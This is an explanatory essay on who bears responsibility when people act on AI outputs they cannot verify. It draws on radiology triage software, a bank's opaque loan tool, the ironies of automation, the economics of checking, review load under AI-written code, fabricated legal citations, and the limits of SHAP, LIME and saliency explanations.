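# Who bears responsibility when people use AI advice they cannot verify

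## AI-supported decisions and the kinds of responsibility

An AI-supported decision is one that a person formally makes after receiving an AI system's output. Examples include a bank employee refusing a loan after seeing a computed credit score and a lawyer filing a brief that a language model drafted. The decision carries that person's name, and they usually have to answer for it. But they often cannot say why the system produced the output, and sometimes they cannot check whether it is correct. The question of who is then responsible for a mistake belongs to philosophy, psychology and law, and it is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

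Radiology, the medical specialty that interprets scans, is a clear example because AI tools are already common there. The Royal College of Radiologists, the specialty's professional body in the UK, found in its 2024 census that 69% of radiology departments were using them.

### A brain scan with two readings

Suppose an elderly woman has a head CT scan in an emergency department after a fall. Before any doctor sees the images, an AI system reports a suspected subdural haematoma, a bleed between the brain and the skull. The radiologist opens the scan, finds a faint bright strip and takes it for a scanner artefact. She has to sign a report that either accepts or rejects the system's finding. If she defers to the system and it is wrong, the patient may go without a blood thinner that she needs. If she overrules it and it is right, the bleed may grow untreated. In a second version, the system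 drafts the whole report, which states that there is no bleeding, and the radiologist, with forty scans waiting, signs it without going through the images.

Real products come close to both versions. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2023), cleared software called Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, which flags four kinds of bleeding on brain CT. The flag moves the whole scan up the radiologist's worklist but does not point to any part of the image, so a radiologist who disagrees with it does not know which spot she is disagreeing about. The manufacturer does not intend the flag to rule out a finding or to serve alone as the basis for a clinical decision. Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, cleared in June 2026 (FDA, 2026), gives her more information by outlining the bright areas on a head scan and computing their volume, for a physician to review alongside the original images. *New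 Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a system close to the second version, an investigational product from Aidoc that drafts complete radiology reports directly from the images.

Four parties matter in the example. The developer, here a software company, builds the AI system or puts it on the market (EU law uses the word "provider"). The deployer, here the hospital, is the organisation that puts the system to use. The user, here the radiologist, receives the output and acts on it. The affected person, here the patient, is the person the user makes a decision about. One party can fill two of these roles. A hospital that trains its own model is both developer and deployer, and someone who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms is both user and affected person.

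In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) accept that an AI system can have tasks and cause harm. But they hold that it cannot have duties, deserve blame or owe compensation, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently.

### Five senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of responsibility. Porter and colleagues adapt his list to AI and divide moral responsibility in two, which gives five senses. Someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. Suppose, for example, that the unread draft missed a small bleed, and the patient suffered brain damage that prompt treatment would have prevented.

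| Sense | Meaning | Whom it fits in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Having the task | The job or duty belongs to one's role | The radiologist, who has to read the scan; the hospital, which has to provide staff and equipment |
| Having caused the outcome | One's act or omission contributed to the harm | The radiologist, the developer and perhaps the hospital |
| Having to give reasons | Others may fairly ask why one acted as one did | The radiologist first of all, since she signed |
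| Deserving blame | One fell short of the care that others could expect | The radiologist, if she had time to look; the hospital's managers, if their schedule left her none |
| Having to pay | The law demands compensation or imposes a penalty | Often the hospital, as her employer |

Causal responsibility extends to more parties than the other kinds. Porter and colleagues suggest a standard legal test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The faulty draft is a cause, because signing a correct draft unread would have done no harm. The signature is also a cause, assuming that a proper look at the images would have revealed the bleed. So is the hospital's schedule, if a shorter worklist would have led her to look. More than one party will usually have caused the harm, and having caused it does not by itself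 show that a party was at fault.

Having to give reasons for a decision is different from deserving blame for it. Suppose that, in the first version of the case, the radiologist compares the bright strip with an earlier scan, concludes with good grounds that it is an artefact, and turns out to be wrong. The patient's family may ask her to justify overruling the system, and she owes them an answer, which she can give. On Porter and colleagues' account, she deserves blame only if the decision was hers to explain and she also fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care.

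A party can be liable for harm without having done anything wrong. Porter and colleagues list causation and a legal duty among the preconditions of liability, which fits negligence, the branch of law they cover in most detail. But *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same taxonomy to safety-critical AI, points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The usual case is an employer who pays for an employee's negligence. Hospitals had layered arrangements of this kind before AI. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) describe German hospitals in which the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment. After a bad outcome, the treating doctor, the medical director, the hospital or all of them may be held to account, depending on their contracts, and the patient may still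 sue the treating doctor personally.

Official documents use the word "responsible" in several of these senses. In the wording the FDA (2025) approved for Rapid OH, software that flags obstructive hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain) on head CT, notified clinicians "are responsible for viewing full images per the standard of care". Here the word refers to a task. The General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, which applies to doctors in the UK, says doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, while those who create, test and update the tools remain responsible for those aspects. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* likewise keeps the doctor responsible for all clinical decisions and actions. In these two documents, the word chiefly means having to answer for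 one's decisions. None of the three documents' statements establishes that a clinician must compensate a patient, because that depends on liability law.

### Task shift and risk shift

AI support can cause a task shift, which changes what the user does, typically from forming a judgement to checking one. It can also cause a risk shift, which changes who bears the blame, penalty or loss when the decision is wrong.

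First Read illustrates a task shift that need not bring a risk shift. Instead of looking at the images and composing her findings, the radiologist receives finished findings and decides whether to let them stand. Her employer, her signature and her legal position can all remain the same. Imaging Technology News reports a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, in which specialists reviewed reports without knowing which had involved the system. They found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with it and 4.4% of those written without it, and in 3.3% and 4.8% of chest X-ray reports, respectively. At those rates, 1,000 CT reports would contain about 24 discrepancies instead of 44, which is a real gain for patients, but the same radiologist would sign the 24 reports' worth of discrepancies that remain. The expected loss would be smaller, but only a change in who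 bears it counts as a risk shift.

The financial cost of a mistake can also move from one party to another while the work stays the same. Suppose the hospital renews its software licence and the new terms include an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues. The radiologist reads scans exactly as before, but the cost of a mistake has moved from the developer to the hospital. If the hospital then turned its employed radiologists into independent contractors who carry their own insurance, the cost would move to them.

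When tasks shift, nothing determines in advance who will bear responsibility. *Who Takes Responsibility for AI?* (Thuis, Li and van Heck, 2023) describes three patterns in decision-making with AI inside one large organisation. People treated responsibility as shared in some cases, as centred on the data scientists in others, and as centred on the business experts in others. The paper attributes these differences to how tasks had shifted and to what people needed, and did, to make the systems explainable.

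In these terms, the problem is that a person has to answer for a decision but lacks the means to verify the AI output behind it. This can happen when the duty passes to someone else. A hospital might ask an emergency doctor, who does not normally report brain scans, to act on the system's reading at night, and she then takes on the duty without the radiologist's training. It can also happen when the person who already has the duty loses the time to check. The radiologist still signs the reports, as she did before the system arrived, but the hospital has cut her reading time because the system now drafts them.

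Verification here means checking whether an output is correct without having to trust the system. The radiologist is better placed to do this than many users because she has the images. In draft guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists asks for a review of the images, amendment of the report if necessary and an independent reassessment of the findings that takes account of anchoring bias, the tendency of a first opinion to influence later judgement. But a full independent reassessment means repeating the original task. If she and the system still disagree about the faint strip, looking at the same images again may not settle the matter, though a follow-up scan might. The bank employee has less evidence to check the output against, because once the bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

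Knowing a system's error rate also doesn't let a radiologist verify an individual flag. The FDA summary reports that, in testing, Rapid OH had a sensitivity of 89.5% (the share of scans with the condition that it flagged) and a specificity of 97.6% (the share of scans without the condition that it left unflagged). Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 scans at the hospital show obstructive hydrocephalus. The system would flag about 18 of those 20 and about 24 of the other 980, so about 18 of its 42 flags would be right. Such figures can justify buying the software, and the radiologist can use them to judge how likely a flag is to be right on average, but she can't use them to determine whether the flag on her screen is right.

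### Sources of opacity

An AI system is opaque when people have no usable explanation of why it gave one output rather than another. Users can sometimes still verify an opaque system's output. For example, any radiologist can see a large bleed on a scan, even without knowing why the system flagged it. Opacity does the most damage when users have no other way to check the output. It has three sources, which call for different remedies.

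Trade secrecy is one reason people cannot verify AI advice. A developer may withhold its model's training data, settings or known weaknesses, and disclosure solves this problem. The FDA summary for the Annalise software shows how useful such information can be. It gives results at several score thresholds for flagging a scan. For subdural and epidural bleeds on thin-slice scans, the lowest threshold caught 91.4% of the bleeds and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the scans without one. The highest caught 86.5% and wrongly flagged 3.1%. A radiologist who knows which threshold her hospital uses knows whether to worry more about missed bleeds or false alarms.

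The user's lack of expertise is another source. The same summary gives the lowest threshold as 0.060177 and identifies the algorithm as a convolutional neural network, a type of model common in image recognition. Few radiologists could make much use of either fact, and fewer still could use the program code. Disclosure helps here only if the hospital trains its doctors to interpret the information or if it reaches someone who already can, such as an outside auditor or a specialist on the hospital's staff.

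The model's complexity would remain even if the developer published everything and every radiologist were a computer scientist. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) explains that people can access the operations that turn an input into an output, but there are too many to survey. The operations are also sub-symbolic, meaning that a single calculation need not stand for anything like "blood" or "bone" and is therefore hard to interpret. Bleher and Braun add that even the developers of such systems struggle to explain a given result. This also makes errors hard to foresee. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Engineers generally discover such faults through extensive testing, because inspecting the model does not reveal them.

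Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle place two conditions on responsibility, and opacity can affect whether a person meets them. The control condition requires that the person could in practice have acted otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that she did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The radiologist can normally refuse to sign, so opacity threatens her knowledge more directly than her control. When nobody seems to meet both conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

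## How AI support turns deciders into checkers

Before the hospital bought any AI system, the radiologist handled each brain scan herself. She looked at the images, formed the first opinion, could revise it until she signed the report, and took the call when the emergency doctor asked what she had seen. With AI support, software usually forms the first opinion, while she usually still signs the report and takes the call.

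| Arrangement | Who forms the first judgement | What the user sees | Who can overrule it | Who signs | Who explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reading | Radiologist | The images | Radiologist, until she signs | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| Flag on the worklist | Software | The images and a flag | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| Drafted report | Software | A finished text, and the images if she opens them | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |
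| Automated loan decision | Software | A result and a short list of reasons | Nobody who meets the customer | The bank issues the decision | Loan consultant |

The radiologist has the same formal powers with the flag as with the drafted report, but the result of doing nothing is different. With a flag, she still has to write down her findings, so there is no report until she has formed a view. A draft is already a complete report, and it stands unless she finds a reason to change it. In the loan arrangement, the employee who deals with the customer can't change the result at all.

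### Explaining a decision one cannot change

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied three organisations in which experts had lost the power to overrule a system but still had to present its decisions to other people. The loan example comes from one of them, a German bank with about 135,000 employees. Its loan consultants used to weigh a customer's circumstances themselves and could, for instance, grant a borderline loan at a higher interest rate. In 2017 management handed these decisions to a machine-learning tool. From then on, the consultants typed in the customer's data and clicked "make a decision". When the tool refused a loan, it produced a page of reasons, which often baffled them. One consultant could not see how an applicant with an above-average income and no debts had an "unstable financial situation".

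The consultants feared looking redundant, so they kept the screen turned away from customers and gave reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold or a poor credit history. When one consultant blamed a customer's credit history, the customer said he had no outstanding debts, and the consultant insisted there must be an entry he did not know about. A customer can't tell whether such a reason came from the tool or from the consultant, which makes it hard to dispute. The consultants rarely found out that their explanations had failed, because most customers apply for a loan only once or a few times in several years, and dissatisfied ones could try another bank.

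Things went better at a plant-breeding company with about 3,000 employees. Its seed sorters judged quality by eye and hand until the company bought machines that combine X-ray and other imaging with a trained model. The machines sorted each seed as soon as they had evaluated it, so nobody could step in. The sorters switched the machines on and off, loaded the seeds and explained the results to the managers who planned the shipments. At first they, too, made up plausible reasons, usually colour or size. But they kept dealing with the same managers, who complained that "colour" did not help them decide which country should get a batch. The sorters then studied the machines' images and ran small projects to learn which image patterns went with slow or uneven growth in the field. Because field growth is evidence that does not come from the model, this work let the sorters check the model as well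 as explain its results better.

The third organisation, a consumer goods firm with more than 200,000 employees, used software to screen job candidates by personality traits. Its recruiters no longer saw CVs or motivation letters. Senior managers had never thought much of the recruiters' judgement, so the recruiters welcomed the scores and presented them as objective data. Then a manager asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad, and why. The recruiters spent four months with the developers designing a new report that compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees. The managers liked it and began to quote it in interviews, but their approval is not evidence that using the scores led to better hires.

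Mayer and colleagues studied authority, meaning whether clients accept what an expert tells them, and did not set out to measure whether the decisions were right. They chose the three cases because each combined a lost veto with a duty to explain, so the study can't show how common that combination is. It does show that an organisation can take away people's power to decide and still require them to explain the decisions, even when they know little about how those decisions were made.

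The division of work can also keep changing after the system arrives. Thuis and colleagues, who found three patterns of responsibility inside one organisation, studied people who were expected to take responsibility for parts of a task they did not understand. Thuis later wrote a dissertation based on more than three years of fieldwork in a large organisation, where responsibility shifted as people, algorithms, tools and processes changed, according to the summary in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *PhD defence T.A.T. (Tamara) Thuis*. Formal arrangements may not describe who does the checking. In *Striving for Responsible AI*, Thuis and Levina (2025) studied a European telecommunications company that wanted to govern its AI work through an official development platform. Employees often used simpler unofficial tools instead, and they made many of the actual rules in meetings where they reviewed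 models together.

### The work that automation leaves over

Engineers had turned factory workers into checkers long before machine learning reached offices. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) analysed process plants, where computers ran the normal operation and a human operator watched over them. She argued that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can. They leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate, often the hardest ones. The operator typically has to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

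Bainbridge saw problems with both tasks. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An operator usually has to take over when something unusual has happened, so she needs more skill than average despite having had less practice than average. Monitoring requires attention, and according to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can sign something without noticing what it says.

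Bainbridge's most serious objection is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", even when the operator is alert and still skilled. The plant installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, who now has to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the computer takes more factors into account than the operator can follow, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the plant bought it because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's sense of what looks acceptable is a poor standard.

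Some of this applies to the radiologist. If the system handles the obviously normal scans, she spends the day on ambiguous ones. Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A radiologist who has never drafted reports herself may likewise be worse at correcting drafts, though that is a prediction and not a finding. But Bainbridge's operator often had minutes or less to save a running process, whereas the radiologist can reopen the images, call a colleague or order another scan. The checker's task is impossible only if she must rely entirely on her own judgement and it is weaker than the system's.

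### Four routes to verification

A user can verify an output by redoing the work, inspecting the reasoning, testing the output against something independent, or relying on the system's measured track record.

To redo the work, the radiologist needs the original evidence, the skill to interpret it and as much time as the task took before, so the system no longer saves her time. She should also form her opinion before she sees the system's, or the two readings will not be independent. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

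Users can inspect reasoning faster if it is a chain of steps they can follow and test one by one, as in a tax calculation or a legal argument. Bainbridge noted that the computer must then work by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if other methods would be technically better. The steps shown must also be the ones that produced the output, which explanation methods for neural networks do not guarantee. The bank's loan consultants had a list of reasons but could not trace how the tool had got from the customer's data to those reasons.

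An independent test lets the user check the advice without assessing the system's reasoning. A follow-up scan can show whether a suspected bleed is real, and a germination test can show whether a batch of seed is good. The test must be available, give a clear result before the user has to decide, and not share the system's weaknesses. Asking the same model again does not qualify, and a second model trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

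A track record is the only one of the four that requires no work on the individual case, but someone must first do a lot of work to establish by another route which earlier outputs were right. Suppose the hospital carefully checks 600 drafted reports and finds no errors. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, which divides 3 by the number of cases, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.5%. This holds only if future scans resemble those in the sample and the developer does not change the model. Even then, the error rate does not show which drafts are wrong.

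How people can check AI output depends heavily on the kind of output. A lawyer who receives a citation to a court case, for example, can look it up in a database of judgments. This takes a minute or two, requires no knowledge of how the model works, and settles whether the case exists.

With a machine-checked proof, the user can skip even more. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules of logic. If it accepts a thousand-page proof written by an AI system, a mathematician can rely on the result without following the argument. But she still has to read the statement that was proved. Suppose it says that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The proof is valid, but whoever wrote the statement forgot to require that the output contain the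 same items as the input.

A radiologist cannot check a prognosis this way. Suppose the system gives the patient a 10% risk that her bleed will grow within a week. Nothing the radiologist can look up today will confirm or refute this. Even the outcome is weak evidence, because one in ten such bleeds should grow if the forecast is accurate. To test the figure, the hospital would have to compare it with the outcomes of a large group of patients given the same forecast. If doctors treat patients with high forecasts, the treatment changes those outcomes. A doctor who acts on a prognosis therefore has to rely on the system's track record, which may be unreliable.

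### When checking is worth its cost

Even where a check is possible, it may not be worth making. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *k* the cost of one check. If catching an error prevents the whole loss, and checking never turns a correct output into a wrong one, checking pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

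Suppose an uncaught error loses 10,000, a check catches half of all errors, and each check costs 50. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100 on average, twice its cost. If the system is wrong 0.5% of the time, a check saves only 25 on average. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 1%.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Error rate 2% | Error rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the system | 20 | 5 |
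| Total cost if the user checks everything | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| Total cost if the user checks nothing | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Errors left under the cheaper policy | 10 | 5 |

A better system can therefore make checking irrational. Patients gain, since five errors get through instead of ten, but the radiologist is in a less comfortable position. With the worse system, she looked at every scan and could at least show that she had looked if she missed something. With the better one, she signs five faulty reports per thousand without looking and still answers for each of them. Skipping a check also looks worse once an error has come to light, because checking that report would have cost 50 and had an even chance of preventing a loss of 10,000.

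Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the error rate is 2% and the hospital pays for the radiologist's time but would bear only 2,000 of the 10,000 loss. A check is then worth 20 to the hospital and costs it 50. A hospital that considered only its own budget would give her no time to check, even though checking is worthwhile when everyone's losses are included.

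Rare, large losses can reverse the result. Suppose the system is wrong 0.5% of the time and one error in fifty costs 1,000,000 instead of 10,000. The average loss per error rises to 29,800 and the value of a check to about 75, so checking pays again. But a hospital might easily overlook this, because such a loss would occur only once in 10,000 outputs. After using the system on 3,000 scans, a hospital would have about a three-in-four chance of never having seen one. If it had seen none and estimated the average loss from its own experience, it would conclude that checking was a waste of money.

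The catch rate can change too. If Bainbridge is right about attention, people get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. Experiments on automation bias test how far people over-trust automated systems. In the example, if the catch rate fell from one half to one fifth, checking would be unprofitable even at an error rate of 2%, because each check would be worth only 40.

Organisations can avoid part of the problem by checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Ruissalo's *Transition to Human-AI Work* uses 66 interviews from 2020 and 2021 to follow a large Finnish accounting company as it introduced software that predicts how to book purchase invoices. In the planned design, the software fills in the account and the VAT value, and lists predictions below a set confidence threshold for an accountant to correct or confirm. Accountants can also switch the software off for specific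 clients or suppliers.

Suppose that a system with such a threshold is wrong 0.5% of the time overall, marks 5% of its outputs as doubtful, and is wrong on 5% of those. With the earlier figures, checking a doubtful output is worth 250 and checking any other is worth about 13, so it makes sense to check only the doubtful ones. However, half of all the errors would be among the outputs that nobody checks. The accountant would also spend her days on the invoices that the software could not handle, which is the leftover work that Bainbridge described.

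### What volume does to review

In the calculation, the cost of a check is fixed. In practice, it rises when AI systems produce more work than people have time to review, because checking one item leaves less time for others. If the cost in the example doubled to 100, the break-even error rate would rise from 1% to 2%, even though the system was no more reliable.

Software development has the best data on this, because programmers' tools record who reviewed what. Developers propose changes to a program by submitting pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the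 number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had reached that goal, and AI tools were writing most of the code.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

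These percentages understate how much went unreviewed, because there were about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. People reviewed roughly 211 of those 310, more than twice as many as before, but the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while roughly doubling the number she approved without comment. The record of an approval without comment is the same whether the reviewer read the pull request carefully or not at all.

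The reduced review did no visible damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. Much of the old reviewing may not have been worth the effort, as the calculation would predict for code with few errors, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, so the results rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a gradual one. Their company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools.

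Reviewers do not seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so it may come from the habits of a few very productive people.

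### Fabricated citations and the lawyer's duty to check

The radiologist's excuse mostly doesn't apply to lawyers who file invented cases, because they could easily have checked whether the cases existed. Language models sometimes cite judgments that do not exist, complete with names, dates and quotations. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

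The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented content. The database had about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The pace has slowed, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the slowdown. He does not think the total is high, all things considered, but it excludes fabrications that no court noticed.

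Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records, but someone without legal training may not know that a citation needs checking. Professionals have also failed to check citations. In one Georgia case with fabricated citations, the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as users of AI. The state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order.

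*Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) is a leading ruling on a lawyer's failure to check AI output. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, found that a lawyer had used AI to draft much or all of a reply brief containing quotations, citations and assertions that the case law did not support. She had not verified the result and was not forthcoming when the judges asked her about it. The court ordered her to pay $2,500. It objected to her failure to check and her evasive answers, both of which were within her control.

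Other appeals courts have specified what the duty covers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* describes a Tenth Circuit ruling against a lawyer whose brief contained seven citations invented by ChatGPT. She said she had not meant to misrepresent anything, but the court applied an objective test and called her conduct reckless. It held that a lawyer must confirm that the cases she cites exist and support her point, and that her quotations are accurate. In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit held that the duties behind this obligation apply "no matter the tools attorneys use", as quoted in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, a commentary from the think tank AEI.

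These courts require lawyers to check citations regardless of whether checking is worth the effort. The duty is the same whether the software invents one citation in ten or one in ten thousand, and buying a specialised product does not discharge it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer. Newer versions may do better, but Charlotin's entries for April 2026 include fabricated citations that he attributes to legal research products from established suppliers.

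Some parts of the duty also take longer than others. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists, and in a few more that it contains the quoted sentence. To find out whether it supports her argument, she may have to read the whole judgment and understand how later courts have treated it, which is much of the work she had hoped to avoid. Hicks describes AI errors in legal work that range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. If better models mainly get rid of the fake cases, the remaining errors will be the ones that take lawyers longest to find.

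## What explanations of AI outputs can and cannot show

A user who wants to check an output by inspecting the reasoning behind it can get only a post-hoc explanation from most current systems. The model itself or a separate method produces this explanation after the output. The explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output. It can sound convincing without being faithful, like the reasons that the German bank's loan consultants made up for refusals they did not understand.

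### How the main methods work

Suppose the bank's tool takes in an applicant's income, debts and employment history, which are called features. It estimates her risk of default at 28%, compared with an average of 12% for all applicants, and she asks why.

Some models are simple enough to explain without a separate explanation method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) lists several such types, including decision trees and additive models. A decision tree reaches a score through a series of checks, such as whether a loan applicant has missed a payment. An additive model assigns points for each feature separately and sums them. In both cases the explanation is the computation itself, so it is faithful. But a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than a neural network.

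LIME is a method for explaining models that nobody can follow. It makes many altered copies of her application and runs the bank's tool on each. It then fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. This produces a number for each feature, perhaps a large positive one for debts and a small negative one for income. The numbers describe the simple model, so they describe the bank's tool only as well as the simple model matches its outputs for applications like hers.

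SHAP divides the 16 points between her score and the average among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how far each one moves the model's expected output, and averages the results over every possible order. With *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

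The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, where *s* is the number of features in *S* and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The shares always add up to the difference. In an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a model gave a borrower a default score of 1.00 against an average of 0.53, and the unpaid loan balance accounted for 0.36 of the 0.47 difference. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so software usually approximates the sum.

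For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map. The simplest kind computes the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up such gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM works from one of the network's last layers instead of the pixels. Each method produces a coloured overlay, so a radiologist might see a warm-coloured patch over the faint bright strip on her scan.

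A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "the tool would have approved a loan of 8,000 instead of 10,000". A program finds the change by running altered applications through the tool, and an employee with access to the tool can check it by entering the new figure. Usually several different changes would have worked, and some, such as being ten years older, may be useless to the applicant. The explanation also describes only the tool, so a change that improves the applicant's score may not necessarily make her more likely to repay.

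Language models can produce prose explanations of their answers. Many write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This procedure does not check the text against the computation inside the model. But the model uses its earlier text as input when generating the rest, so the written steps, unlike a heat map, can help produce the answer.

### One model, two correct explanations

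Even the exact mathematics of SHAP leaves a choice open. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example. A model takes two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value of feature 1. Feature 2 always equals feature 1, and both are 1 in half of all cases. Feature 1 might be the bank's record of whether an applicant missed a payment, and feature 2 the credit bureau's record of the same thing.

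For an applicant who missed a payment, both features are 1 and the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so SHAP divides the remaining 0.5 between the two features. To calculate the shares, it needs the expected output when only some of the features are known. There are two standard ways to fill in the unknown features. The interventional variant draws their values at random from the whole population, while the conditional variant uses values that fit the known features.

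| Features known | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional variant, feature 1 raises the expected output by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and feature 2 never changes it, so feature 1 gets a credit of 0.5 and feature 2 gets 0. Under the conditional variant, whichever feature comes first raises the expected output by 0.5, because knowing its value also means knowing the other's. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.25.

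Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional variant, because changing only the credit bureau's record would not change the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes drawbacks of both variants. Calculating interventional shares requires running the model on nonexistent applicants who missed a payment according to one record but not the other, and the model may behave oddly on inputs unlike anything in its training data. The conditional variant avoids this but gives credit to features that the model does not use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a diabetes model on data from 442 patients. Seven of its ten features had no effect on the output, but all seven received some credit.

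An auditor sometimes wants an explanation to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If a lending model uses postcodes and never sees ethnicity, the conditional variant can reveal that postcode stands in for ethnicity, while the interventional variant gives ethnicity zero credit. Both variants are correct by their own definitions, but a consultant who reads out "the credit bureau's record counted for half" should know which one the software uses, and neither shows whether the applicant would have repaid.

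### Proved limits on attribution

Users often read attribution scores as advice, but a high positive score for an applicant's number of credit cards does not show that closing one would lower her risk. Suppose the tool considers only the number of cards, and puts the risk at 30% for people with five, 28% for six and 26% for seven. She has six and the average risk is 12%, so her cards get a score of +16 points, the whole difference from the average. Closing one would raise her risk to 30%.

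*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who sees only the feature scores from some common explanation methods has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that meet two conditions. Their scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and when a model simply sums separate effects, they score each feature by its own effect. If the possible models are about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, some will share the same scores but behave in opposite ways near the case being explained.

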